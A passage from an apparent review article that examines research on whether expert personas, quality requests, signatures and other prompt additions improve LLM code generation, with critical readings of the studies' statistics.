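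Training a model on such a sentence does not always make the sentence effective either. He and Vechev trained the whole model further, with one of the two comments attached to secure code and the other to vulnerable code. The comments still gave no control over security, and the model lost its ability to write working programs.

Other researchers have had more success by labelling training data on a larger scale. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a model that DeepMind trained on contest solutions, each tagged "CORRECT SOLUTION" or "INCORRECT SOLUTION". At test time the researchers always supplied the "CORRECT SOLUTION" tag. Leaving it out lowered the scores, though not significantly. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), a base model trained further on documents with quality labels averaged 53.1 across its benchmarks with the label "medium-high", 6.3 points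 more than with no label. Oddly, the "high" label scored lower than "medium-high". The "low" label scored the same as no label.

These conditions favour a cue, because the researchers had created the link between label and quality themselves. If deliberate labels add about 6 points, a 7-point gain from a comment and a file name is surprisingly large, which is another reason to suspect that something besides authorship contributed to it. The comparison is rough, though, because the benchmarks differ.

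### The same sentence after instruction tuning

StarCoder and CodeGen could use the comment only as evidence about the file. An instruction-tuned model can also treat it as a request, but it has already been trained to give good answers, which is why the cue in the earlier worked example added less after tuning.

Li and colleagues gave StarCoder a long prompt describing a helpful and knowledgeable technical assistant, followed by sample conversations. StarCoder then answered questions and followed instructions without any instruction tuning, though the researchers call the result "brittle". A base model can continue a text in which somebody carries out requests, but a HumanEval prompt doesn't provide such a text.

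*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024) reports how six base models changed after ordinary instruction tuning, with no training aimed at security and no cue in the prompt. The share of secure programs rose for all six, by 2.8 to 9.6 points. HumanEval pass@1 rose by 5.5 to 9.5 points for four models, stayed level for one and fell by 2.9 points for the other.

CodeLlama-7B is the clearest example of where such gains can come from. With tuning, its pass@1 rose from 28.6% to 36.8%, while its pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts works, stayed at about 54%. Tuning made a good answer more likely on the first attempt, which is what an expertise claim is supposed to do, but didn't widen the range of tasks the model could solve in ten attempts. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) reports a similar pattern with far more attempts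 per task. Tuned models did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts their base versions often caught up or overtook them, probably because the base models' answers varied more. A cue has less room to improve the first answer when a model's answers are already much alike.

WizardCoder, a tuned version of StarCoder, scored 57.3% on HumanEval in the comparison that Gunasekar and colleagues compiled, against 40.8% for StarCoder with its prefix. On MBPP it scored 51.8%, slightly below plain StarCoder. Tuning and the prefix both produced a large gain on HumanEval and none on MBPP. One possible reason is that both got the model to treat a HumanEval task as something to finish, but WizardCoder also learned from a large set of worked examples, so the similar results are weak evidence of a shared cause.

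There is also reason to expect the gain to grow. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) compares base and tuned versions of code models on completing a function from its beginning and on filling a gap in existing code. The tuned versions were better at completion and worse at filling gaps. The researchers conclude that tuning makes a model depend more on natural language and less on the surrounding code, to a degree that varies between model families. If so, an English sentence could influence a tuned model more than its base version. The study did not test expertise claims or quality requests, so it does not show which effect is stronger.

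To find out, researchers would need to give the same sentence to the base and tuned versions of one code model, but no published experiment seems to have done this. Standard evaluations make the comparison harder because they adapt the prompt to each kind of model. *OctoPack* (2023), for example, gives tuned models an explicit instruction along with the task, but gives base models only the task. *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (2024) tests a request for "a fast implementation", but only on tuned models. It also finds that, even without the request, the tuned models' working code was usually faster than the base models'. For one DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters, tuning improved the efficiency score by 19%.

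The closest available substitute comes from the two security studies. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* tested four tuned models with a general request to make sure the code was secure. The share of secure programs rose by 1.8 points for CodeLlama-Instruct, 2.1 for Mistral-Instruct, 3.6 for OctoCoder and 4.5 for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. The researchers judged these gains too small to matter. A more concrete requirement, naming the weakness to avoid, raised the share by 2.7 to 7.7 points over the plain task.

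These figures and He and Vechev's null result on CodeGen don't establish that a sentence about security does more for tuned models than for base models, because CodeGen received a claim, whereas the tuned models received a request they could simply follow. The models and most of the tasks also differed. A proper test would be easy to run, because developers such as DeepSeek have released both base and tuned versions of their code models. It could put the same comment at the top of the same file for both versions, at one temperature, with a neutral comment of equal length as the control and a separate count of functions left blank.

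## A developer persona that follows best practices, tested across 7,072 prompts

In *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024) varied a persona and four other additions to the prompt independently, whereas the StarCoder test had changed three things at once. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Small, three instruction-tuned models that were current when the study first appeared in December 2024.

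### Thirty-two versions of every task

The tasks came from CoderEval, a benchmark of functions taken from 43 real Python projects, each with a description and tests. Khojah and colleagues dropped nine functions whose human-written solutions failed the tests, leaving 221. They also edited each description by hand to give only the function's purpose. One full description is "Convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format." They then prepared five additions for every task.

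| Addition | Content for the nanoseconds task |
|---|---|
| Persona | A software developer who follows best practices |
| Signature | `def hydrate_time(nanoseconds, tz=None)` |
| Examples | Two inputs with their correct outputs |
| Package list | time, pytz and datetime, as packages the function may use |
| Step-by-step request | An instruction to think carefully and explain each step |

Each addition could be present or absent, which gives 2⁵ = 32 prompts per task and 7,072 in all. Each model answered every prompt three times at a temperature of 0.2.

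Testing every combination in this way is called a full factorial design. Its advantage is that every prompt with the persona has a partner that is identical except for the persona. There are 16 such pairs of combinations, and the overall effect of the persona is

average over the 16 pairs of (pass@1 with the persona − pass@1 without it).

The same data also show whether the persona's effect depends on the rest of the prompt, for example by comparing the eight pairs that include a signature with the eight that don't. A study that adds a persona only to a bare task description can't make this comparison. But the 7,072 prompts cover only 221 tasks, so the design does not remove the noise that comes from a limited sample of tasks.

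A factorial design also can't separate the parts of a single addition. The persona is a software developer who "follows best coding practices for maintainability", such as avoiding code smells and writing simple, clean code. Only the words "software developer" come close to an expertise claim. The rest is a request for quality, including avoiding the code smells that the researchers later counted. Jadhav and colleagues' senior developer persona also mixes a claim with instructions. Splitting the maintainability persona into two additions would have doubled the experiment to 14,144 prompts, but it would have shown which part mattered.

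### Why a signature helped and the persona did not

GPT-4o did worst with the step-by-step request alone, passing 47.1% of tasks, and best with a signature and examples, passing 57.5%. The gap is about 23 of the 221 tasks. Signatures significantly raised the pass rate on all three models, and examples did so on GPT-4o and Llama 3. The persona, the package list and the step-by-step request had no significant effect on any model.

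Averaged over all the prompts, GPT-4o passed only 52.2%, Llama 3 50.5% and Mistral 46.9%, so a ceiling effect can't explain this null result. The persona may still have had an effect of about one percentage point that the study was too small to detect.

The way the functions failed explains much of the difference. About 61% of GPT-4o's failures were functions that crashed when run, and nearly all the rest ran but gave a wrong answer. Fewer than 1% were invalid Python. Many functions crashed because they didn't fit the code that called them. Models caused a TypeError more often when they weren't given a signature. Python raises this error when, for instance, a function receives the wrong number of arguments.

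The nanoseconds task shows how this can happen. Its description doesn't mention a time zone, but the signature includes one. A programmer who saw only the description could write an excellent function with one argument, and it would crash when a test supplied two. The examples also show that the time zone is an offset in seconds and how to format the result. Programming skill wouldn't reveal these requirements, and the persona doesn't include them.

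Khojah and colleagues also read 40 failed functions, chosen at random from those that had passed with some other prompt. Some failed because the model had missed that the function belonged to a class, which the signature shows by listing "self" as an argument. Others failed because the description left out an edge case or an input format that the examples supplied. When a prompt included a signature, a larger share of the remaining failures were functions that ran but gave wrong answers. Better programming might have prevented some of those, but the persona didn't measurably help there either.

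Signatures probably help more on CoderEval than they would in everyday use. In 144 of the 221 tasks, the original function uses code from elsewhere in its class, file or project that the prompt doesn't show. All three models passed close to 90% of the functions that needed only Python's standard library, but just 31% to 41% of those that depended on the rest of their class. A developer working in an editor usually gives the model some of the missing context.

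More information didn't always help. The prompt listed the packages the models could import, but when a package was local to the project or unfamiliar, the models sometimes invented functions for it. An early wording said that the function "uses" the packages, which led to more mistakes because the function often needed only some of them. The researchers changed it to say that the function had access to the packages but didn't necessarily use them.

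### Fewer code smells, but not simpler code

To measure quality, Khojah and colleagues ran Pylint on the functions that had passed their tests. They found fewer code smells with the persona, the package list or the step-by-step request, and more with signatures or examples. The largest contrast they describe is in docstrings, the short descriptions at the top of Python functions. Docstrings were missing from 71% of GPT-4o's passing functions with examples alone, compared with 22% with the persona, the package list and the step-by-step request together.

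We can't determine from that contrast how much the persona contributed, because the two prompts differ in four of the five additions. Khojah and colleagues call the persona's effect on quality small.

The researchers also measured two kinds of complexity. Cyclomatic complexity counts the separate paths through a function, so each "if" or loop adds to it. Cognitive complexity gives extra weight to nesting, which makes code harder to follow. They compared each generated function with the human-written solution to the same task using a statistic called A12, the chance that a generated function is more complex than a human one, with ties counting as half. A value below 0.5 means that the generated code tends to be simpler. With the persona, A12 for cyclomatic complexity was 0.466 on GPT-4o, 0.401 on Llama 3 and 0.408 on Mistral. The differences from human code for Llama 3 and Mistral are statistically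 significant but small.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of ways to improve generated code, credits the persona with fewer smells and lower complexity. But the complexity was lower only in comparison with human code, and it was just as low when the prompt contained only the task. The original study reports cyclomatic complexity with and without the persona for four versions of the prompt.

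| Rest of the prompt | GPT-4o, A12 without → with persona | Llama 3 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.445 → 0.466 | 0.401 → 0.401 | 0.384 → 0.408 |
| Package list | 0.403 → 0.442 | 0.410 → 0.412 | 0.412 → 0.424 |
| Signature | 0.460 → 0.475 | 0.430 → 0.440 | 0.444 → 0.442 |
| Package list and step-by-step request | 0.448 → 0.451 | 0.442 → 0.431 | 0.409 → 0.433 |

A12 is slightly higher with the persona in nine of the twelve comparisons, lower in two and the same in one. These differences are too small to show that the persona made code more complex, but they don't suggest that it made code simpler. There may have been little to simplify, since the human functions had an average cyclomatic complexity of only 4.57. Simpler code also isn't always better. Khojah and colleagues point out that generated functions may be simpler because they skip unusual cases that the human version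 handles and the tests don't check.

The evidence that the persona lowers correctness is also weak. The paper describes the persona's quality gain as coming "at the expense of slightly lower correctness", but the drop was not significant. The evidence for a trade-off is stronger for signatures and examples, which raised both the pass rate and the number of code smells.

### Different functions under each prompt

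The researchers analysed only passing functions, so Pylint checked a different set of functions for each prompt. A signature lets a model solve some harder tasks, and solutions to harder tasks may have more smells. The signature would then appear to make code worse even if it changed nothing on the tasks the model could already solve. Khojah and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that it can't fully explain such large differences.

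A rough calculation supports the paper on the docstring result. GPT-4o solved about 104 tasks with its worst prompt and about 127 with its best. If the larger set contained all of the smaller one, 22% of the shared functions lacked docstrings, and all 23 extra functions lacked them too, the rate in the larger set would be 36%, still far below 71%. The two sets may overlap less than this assumes, which would leave more room for selection, but selection would need to have a very large effect to close the gap.

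Selection bias is less of a concern for the persona than for the signature, because the persona barely changed the pass rate. Selection bias could still explain a difference of a few points. The simplest fix would be to compare code smells only on tasks that a model solved under both prompts.

Pylint's definition of a smell is a more serious limitation. The researchers kept ten kinds of message, and five concern conventions: missing docstrings for functions or classes, long lines, naming style and the order of imports. A function can be badly designed even if it has a docstring that helps the next programmer. Nobody in the study tried to modify the code, which would have tested maintainability more directly.

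Some of the messages may also come from the test setup. For example, Pylint reports an unused argument if the signature lists one that the solution doesn't need. Pylint also reported undefined variables in functions that had passed their tests. Many of these were probably names defined elsewhere in the project. Dong (2025), in *Code Quality of Open-Source LLM*, found 397 such messages in the human-written solutions to CoderEval and a second benchmark.

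### A request for clean code against a claim of expertise

Dong's master's thesis also comes closer to separating the two parts of the persona. Dong tested three open models on CoderEval with several prompts. One asked for code that "is clean and avoids code smells". Another told the model to act as a software quality expert and give the output such an expert would, without saying what the code should be like. Dong told the models to leave out docstrings and ignored Pylint's messages about them, so neither prompt could look good just by producing more docstrings.

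| Model | Smells per solution, task only | With the clean-code request | With the quality-expert persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 1.70 | 1.41 | 1.65 |
| Phi-4 | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.74 | 1.00 | 1.52 |

Asking for clean code reduced code smells more than the persona did on all three models. Only one of the six reductions was statistically significant, the drop from 1.74 to 1.00 when Dong asked Qwen2.5-Coder for clean code. About half of that drop came from bad indentation, which fell from 87 cases to none and which a code formatter could also have fixed. On the second benchmark, which has harder tasks, the request had no significant effect on any model.

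Dong analysed every solution that Python could parse, whether or not it worked. This avoids comparing different sets of passing functions, but it doesn't show whether the cleaner code was also correct. Dong also generated only one solution per task and didn't compare the quality request directly with the persona. Even so, the results suggest that most of the effect of Khojah and colleagues' persona came from its request for quality.

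Khojah and colleagues believe much the same. They cite earlier research in which personas failed to improve results, and suggest that this finding applies only to simple personas such as "software developer". In their view, a persona is more useful for adding quality requirements. Their experiment can't confirm this, because it had no version with the job title alone. If they are right, a developer could leave out the role and just state the requirements.

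There is some evidence that the persona also made the functions more similar to the solutions written by the projects' own developers. Scores rose on CrystalBLEU, a measure that counts shared sequences of up to four tokens and discounts those common to most code. This is roughly what the conditioning argument predicts. But the scores were low under every prompt (between 7.5% and 16.8% for Llama 3), and the greater similarity didn't raise the pass rate.

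### Combining the additions

Khojah and colleagues found that combining techniques, such as a signature to improve correctness and a persona to reduce smells, usually improved neither correctness nor smells. On GPT-4o, prompts with only the signature and examples did better than prompts with all five additions. Adding examples to a prompt that already had the persona and the step-by-step request could raise the number of smells by more than a third. The researchers advise against combining many techniques, and note that developers can often fix a wrong argument or a missing docstring faster than they can write another prompt.

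The researchers found broadly similar effects on two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a later paper, also gives little reason to expect much from general wording. It concludes that stated quality requirements help less than expected.

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested two engineer personas, one minimalist and one thorough, on newer models. Claude Opus wrote 30% less text with the minimalist persona and more with the thorough one, but neither made its code more correct. The study used only 12 tasks, so it could easily have missed a small gain. The change in length suggests that the model responded to the working style in the persona, much as it would to an instruction to be brief or thorough.

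## A senior developer with fifteen years of experience, and rules added to the system prompt

Khojah and colleagues' persona combined a job title with a request for maintainable code. Jadhav and colleagues put the two in different parts of the prompt, so their experiment comes closer to measuring each on its own. They varied three things:

- The system prompt was empty, introduced the model as a developer, or introduced it as the senior Python developer with 15 years of experience.
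- The user's message began with the task itself, with a note that the work was important and needed thoroughness and accuracy, or with an emergency in which a production system had failed and a job was at stake.
- The model could answer in plain code, or had to put the code in a JSON object or between XML tags.

This makes 27 prompts. The researchers gave each one to five OpenAI models for all 164 HumanEval+ tasks, which produced 22,140 programs.

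### Seniority against a request for thoroughness

Four of the models answer directly, without a hidden reasoning stage. The table gives their average pass@1 in percent. Each figure averages nine prompts.

| Model | No persona | Developer | Senior developer | No opening text | Thoroughness and accuracy | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.5 | 78.3 | 77.8 | 76.6 | 78.7 | 80.2 |
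| GPT-4o | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 86.2 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.9 | 88.1 | 88.3 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 89.1 |

The largest persona effect is a 1.7-point drop, for the senior developer on GPT-4o-mini. Comparing the two developer personas is a cleaner test of an expertise claim, because both prompts assign a role. Those differences range from −0.5 to +0.8 points, even though the senior persona also mentions edge cases. The researchers took a single greedy answer per task and prompt. Averaging over nine prompts removes some of the noise, but all nine use the same 164 tasks, so the study could easily have missed an effect of a point or so in either direction.

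The note about thoroughness and accuracy, which is a quality request, helped more, raising GPT-4o's average by 5.4 points. Added to the plain prompt, it raised GPT-4o's score from 79.3% to 87.8%, which meant solving 14 more tasks. When GPT-4o had to return JSON in the role of a developer, the note raised its score from 75.0% to 84.8%.

The same note had no effect on the two GPT-4.1 models. It had little left to improve, since GPT-4.1 failed only about 18 tasks without it and the best of the 27 prompts reached just 90.9%. Jadhav and colleagues offer a different explanation, the GPT-4.1 family's extra training in following instructions. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the family with that training also started with higher scores.

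It is also unclear whether the words "thoroughness" and "accuracy" caused the improvement. On every model except GPT-4o, the emergency text did better than the request for care. Any opening text might have helped. Jadhav and colleagues describe a user message that combined the opening text, the format instructions and the unfinished function. Without opening text, format instructions or a persona, the model received only the unfinished function and had to guess what to do with it. A neutral sentence such as "Complete this function" would have been a useful control.

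The four models could write at most 512 tokens per answer, which may also have affected the results. A model that explained its approach at length might run out of tokens before it finished the function, so a prompt that led to shorter explanations could appear to improve the programming. Jadhav and colleagues don't report how many answers reached the limit.

### A loss of 12.2 points that left the score where it began

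Jadhav and colleagues' main finding concerns combinations. They measured the effect of each addition alone, added those effects to the score of the plain prompt, and compared the total with what the full combination scored:

interaction = actual score − (plain score + format effect + persona effect + urgency effect).

A negative value means the combination did worse than expected from the effects of its parts. The most negative value, −12.2 points, came from GPT-4o-mini with JSON output, the senior developer and the request for thoroughness. The paper reports some of the single effects, and the others can be worked out from its published predictions.

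| Prompt for GPT-4o-mini | pass@1 | Change from the plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.8% | |
| JSON only | 79.3% | +5.5 |
| Senior developer only | 71.3% | −2.4 |
| Thoroughness and accuracy only | 82.3% | +8.5 |
| Sum of the three effects | 85.4% | +11.6 |
| All three together | 73.2% | −0.6 |

Jadhav and colleagues translate the 12.2 points into about 20 additional failing programs, but they count those failures against a predicted score higher than GPT-4o-mini achieved with any of the 27 prompts. The full combination solved one fewer task than the plain prompt. It did cancel the gains from JSON and from the request for thoroughness. It solved ten fewer tasks than JSON alone, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076). Seniority doesn't seem to be responsible, because the same combination with an ordinary developer also scored 73.2%.

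The plain score has an unusually large influence on this calculation. Each of the three effects is a score minus the plain score, so the formula is the same as

interaction = actual score − (sum of the three single-addition scores) + 2 × plain score.

The interaction would have been zero if GPT-4o-mini had solved ten more tasks with the plain prompt, scoring 79.9%. All eight three-way combinations had negative interactions on this model, but they share the same plain-prompt score, so they are not independent evidence.

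The plain score may have been too low. In *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Midolo, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini ten times on each of 163 HumanEval+ tasks, and it solved 145 of them, or 89%, at least once. That is 15 points above the plain score. Ten attempts give the model more chances than one, but a gap that large is surprising because they ran it at temperature zero, where repeated answers tend to be much alike.

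GPT-4o's results show another weakness of adding effects together. Adding the separate effects of XML, the senior developer persona and the request for thoroughness predicted a score of 94.5%. The actual score was 87.8%, which counts as an interaction of −6.7 points even though it was the highest GPT-4o reached with any prompt. If two additions each fix the same ten failures, adding their effects predicts twenty fixes, but using both still fixes only ten. The results support Jadhav and colleagues' advice to test the whole prompt that a system will use, but they are weak evidence that combining a persona with other instructions does harm.

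The fifth model, o3-mini, reasons before it answers. It scored 59.8% with the plain prompt, well below the much simpler GPT-4o-mini, and at least 77% with every other prompt. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a required format gives the model a template that complements its hidden reasoning. That wouldn't explain why a persona with no format requirement also raised the score by at least 17 points. A more ordinary explanation is that when o3-mini was given only the function, it often answered in a form from which the test software couldn't extract a working program. Reading a few dozen of the failed answers would probably show whether this is right. Until somebody does, the jump from 59.8% is weak evidence about the effect of personas or formats.

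### Four rules after the same claim of skill

Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, tested five system prompts that all begin "You are a highly skilled code generator." The shortest has no rules after that sentence, and each longer prompt keeps the earlier rules and adds one more. Because all five prompts make the same claim of skill, the study can't show whether that claim helps.

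Cheng and Mastropaolo tested GPT-OSS-20B, a general model from OpenAI, and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The tasks came from CoderEval, the benchmark that Khojah and colleagues used, but included 230 in Java as well as 230 in Python. Cheng and Mastropaolo compared every longer prompt with the shortest one. The next table instead compares each prompt with the one just before it, to show the effect of each added rule. It covers the tests without worked examples and averages the change in pass@1 over the four models and two languages.

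| Rule added | Change at temperature 0 | Change at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the given signature, parameters and return type | +2.2 points | −0.6 points |
| Handle invalid inputs and runtime errors with exceptions | −2.5 points | +0.6 points |
| Think through the purpose step by step, in private | +0.8 points | −0.7 points |
| Handle enough edge cases to pass all potential unit tests | −1.1 points | +0.4 points |

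Every average changes sign with the temperature, so none of the rules had a dependable effect. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, signatures helped when they were added to prompts that otherwise lacked them. The rule here reminds the model to follow a signature it already has, so the two are not comparable.

The edge-case rule is the most direct request for code that passes its tests. At temperature 0, it lowered the score in six of the eight pairings of model and language. The largest drop was for GPT-OSS-20B in Python, from 22.6% to 17.0%, and the largest gain was for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen in Python, from 20.4% to 22.6%. When the models had five attempts per task, the share of tasks solved at least once fell in seven pairings and stayed the same in the eighth, though most of these drops were one to three tasks. The rule doesn't specify any edge cases, so it gives a model that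 already tries to write correct code no information about what the tests contain.

Model size mattered more than any single rule. The smallest Qwen solved 32.6% of the Java tasks with no rules, 35.7% with the signature rule, and about 27% once the prompt also asked for error handling. It did significantly worse with each of the three longest prompts than with the shortest. The largest Qwen solved 37.4% with no rules and 42.6% with the first three rules, which was the only significant gain at temperature 0 without examples.

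The rules did make a large difference when the prompt contained three worked examples and the language was Java. The largest Qwen scored 37.4% with neither rules nor examples. Giving it the same three examples for every task lowered its score to 7.0%, and adding the first two rules raised it to 29.6%. The models had probably copied features of the examples that didn't suit the task, and the rules partly corrected this. The one clear exception was GPT-OSS-20B with examples chosen for their similarity to the task. At temperature 1, its score rose from 27.8% with no rules to 44.8% with all four, slightly above its best result without examples.

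Only two of the study's Python comparisons were significant. Both involved the smallest Qwen model with five attempts per task, and their effects went in opposite directions. Cheng and Mastropaolo suggest that instructions have more effect in Java because its syntax and types are stricter.

In one of their Java tasks, which was to write a method that reads a stream of data into a buffer, asking for robust code improved the program but didn't help it pass. With all four rules, the largest Qwen wrote a loop that read to the end of the stream, which is safer, but the method also reset a variable called `readPointer`. The project's own solution tracks its position with `pointer` and `size`, and the generated method failed. The only version that passed came from the prompt with three rules. It read the stream in a single step, which can fail on real streams, and left the position variables alone.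 Knowing the names `pointer` and `size` would have helped the model more than any of the four rules.

### When error handling breaks working code

Developers have good reason to ask for robust code. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) found that 43.1% of the code that models wrote for CoderEval was less robust than the human version, often because the model had left out a check. Where a check was missing, "if" was among the model's three most probable next tokens 69% of the time, so a small change to the prompt might seem enough to make the model add the check.

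In *RobuNFR*, Lin, Kim and colleagues (2025) worded a request for error handling in ten different ways and compared the results with those from a prompt that gave only the task.

| Model | HumanEval, task only → error handling | MBPP, task only → error handling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72.5% → 68.3% | 67.8% → 42.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% → 88.3% | 74.4% → 71.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.4% → 81.8% | 76.0% → 69.3% |
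| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.2% → 73.1% | 72.4% → 47.5% |

The models did what the prompt asked. On HumanEval, GPT-4o went from about one exception-handling statement per 400 lines to nearly one per ten. But a function will fail the tests if it rejects an input that is valid in the tests, or if it catches an error and returns a message instead of the expected value. The prompt doesn't specify which inputs are invalid or how to handle them, so the model has to invent both.

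GPT-3.5-turbo's scores on MBPP also varied with the wording, with a standard deviation of almost 14 points across the ten versions of the same request. Some versions asked for more than most developers would want, such as "Implement multiple exception handling strategies", so a milder request would probably lead to smaller losses. A program that fails these tests because it checks its inputs may also be acceptable elsewhere.

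### Asking a coding agent to write tests

An agent that can run code can also respond to a request for well-tested work by writing tests and using the results. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, measured whether this helps on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. The standard prompt already advised the agent to test edge cases, yet GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file for only 12 of the 500 issues. When the researchers told it to write at least one, it did so for another 466.

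GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues both with the standard prompt and with the instruction to write tests. With the instruction, it solved 27 issues that it had failed under the standard prompt, failed 27 that it had solved, and produced about 20% more output. Gemini 3 Pro solved 366 issues with the instruction and 371 without it. When told not to write tests, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer issues and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer. None of the four differences is significant, but the interval for GPT-5.2 allows a true effect of up to 2.8 points in either direction.

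These results don't show that testing is useless, because an agent told not to create test files can still run the project's existing tests or try out a command. The test files that agents do write contain more statements that print values than statements that check them, so they serve largely to show what the code does. When an agent has misunderstood an issue, its tests usually contain the same misunderstanding. Chen, Peng and colleagues took the results for the standard prompt from a public leaderboard, and some of those runs used an earlier version of the agent software.

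Giving an agent a list of relevant tests seems to work better than telling it to work test-first. *TDAD* (2026) describes a tool that traces which existing tests a change could affect and gives the agent the list. The list helped the agent break 70% fewer previously passing tests. Without the list, instructions to follow a test-first procedure made smaller models break more of those tests.

The effect of building tests into the whole process also varies between models. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), agents built web applications from written requirements, and the agent writing the code received any test failures. The applications' accuracy rose from 65.1% to 87.3% with MiniMax M3 and by 23.7 points with a second model, but fell by 0.8 points with a third. When this process works, it gives the model new information about its mistakes, which a sentence in the prompt cannot provide.

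### What failing prompts lacked

Midolo and colleagues collected tasks that a model had failed ten times out of ten and looked at what had to change in the prompt before it succeeded. The tasks came from HumanEval+, MBPP+ (MBPP with more tests) and BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that use many Python libraries. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek Coder V2.

For each failed task, the researchers gave the model its faulty program and the error messages, with up to five chances to correct the code. If it succeeded, it rewrote the original prompt to include whatever had been missing. The researchers tried the new prompt ten times and counted the task as repaired if at least one program passed. Across the four models, a task always failed in 2,369 cases, and the procedure repaired 690 of them, or 29%.

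The researchers then read the repaired prompts and sorted the changes in 627 of them. They set aside changes that gave away the code or included details that only someone who had read the tests could know. One prompt could contain several kinds of change.

| Change to the prompt | Share of repaired prompts |
|---|---|
| Details of the algorithm, such as a formula or definition | 57% |
| Format of inputs and outputs, including special cases | 44% |
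| More examples of inputs and results | 24% |
| Conditions that the result must meet | 23% |
| Which libraries to use, and for what | 19% |
| Which errors to raise, and when | 12% |
| Firmer wording, such as "must" for "should" | 9% |
| Conditions that the input must meet | 7% |
| Consistent names for variables | 3% |
| Both sides of a condition spelled out | 1% |

Most of these are concrete requirements. One MBPP+ task was to convert a decimal number to binary "with no leading zeros", but its prompt didn't mention negative numbers. The repair added an instruction to put a minus sign in front of them. Another task used the Jacobsthal numbers without defining them, and the repair supplied the formula. Asking the model to cover every edge case would have supplied neither detail. Midolo and colleagues likewise advise against phrases such as "handle the error gracefully" and recommend naming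 the error and the condition that triggers it. One repair added that the function should raise a `KeyError` if a product was missing from the dictionary.

The procedure was unlikely to produce personas or quality requests, so the table doesn't show that they are useless. The models had just seen a list of errors and a working program, and the researchers asked them for a prompt with enough detail to reproduce the program. No one tested the changes one at a time, so some may have contributed nothing. A fairer comparison would add "you are an expert" to the prompts for the same 2,369 failures and count how many it repaired.

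Experiments that vary the task description mostly agree with the table. In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) wrote each task at several levels of detail and found that explicit inputs and outputs, named edge cases and a breakdown into steps accounted for most of the improvement. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025) tested the reverse by making HumanEval descriptions worse. GPT-4 wrote programs that ran but gave wrong results for 24% of the original descriptions, 54% of incomplete ones, 65% of ambiguous ones and 89% of contradictory ones.

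Extra detail can also mislead a model. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) covers ten models and finds almost no net effect from degrading the prompts of LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark. It also examines whether gains and losses cancelled out in that average, and gives an example in which a model failed with the complete description and succeeded with the vaguer one.

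## The 2026 finding that expert personas lower coding scores

Most of the experiments described so far found that telling a model it is an expert has little effect, good or bad. In March 2026, however, Hu, Rostami and Thomason of the University of Southern California reported lower coding scores in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They gave models an expert persona for each kind of task. Models given the coding persona scored 0.65 points lower on a ten-point scale than the same models with no persona. TechRadar's *Stop telling AI it's an expert programmer* presented this result as a rule for everyone who uses AI to write code.

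The 0.65 figure comes from one model with 7 billion parameters answering ten coding questions, and another language model scored the answers. Scores fell by more for two other models in the study and rose for two.

### Ten questions and a judge

Hu and colleagues tested six open models. Five have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the sixth, Mixtral, combines eight sub-networks of roughly that size. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the twelve personas used in the tests. Eight were experts in particular fields and four were general characters, such as a safety monitor. Each persona had versions of about 150, 75 and 5 tokens.

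The eight experts match the eight categories of MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that each have a follow-up. Qwen3-32B, the judge, scored every answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and clarity. The coding score is the average of these scores over the ten coding questions and their follow-ups, and nobody ran the programs.

The shortest coding persona is "You are a software engineer." The longest describes a senior engineer who handles edge cases, validates inputs and writes code that passes all tests on the first run. It also includes instructions to be concise and avoid excessive comments. It is mostly a list of quality requests, like Khojah and colleagues' persona.

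| Model | No persona | Average of all twelve personas | Coding expert | Change with coding expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.40 | 7.48 | 6.75 | −0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.30 | 7.92 | 7.15 | −1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.00 | 7.36 | 7.35 | −1.65 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.70 | 6.13 | 6.30 | +0.60 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.10 | 6.33 | 6.55 | +1.45 |

The drop that Hu and colleagues quote in their text matches Qwen2.5-7B's, which is the least certain of the three losses. The paper gives margins of 0.58 and 1.0 for Qwen's two scores. If those are standard errors of independent scores, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 1.2 points, nearly twice the drop. By the same calculation, Llama's loss is a little under two standard errors and Mistral's is about three. Comparing the scores question by question would be more sensitive.

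With only ten questions, one bad answer can change the average a lot. The paper gives an example from maths, where Mistral's score on a question about two dice fell from 9 to 1.5 when it had the mathematician persona. If the score on one coding question fell that far, the coding average would drop by 0.75, which is more than Qwen lost.

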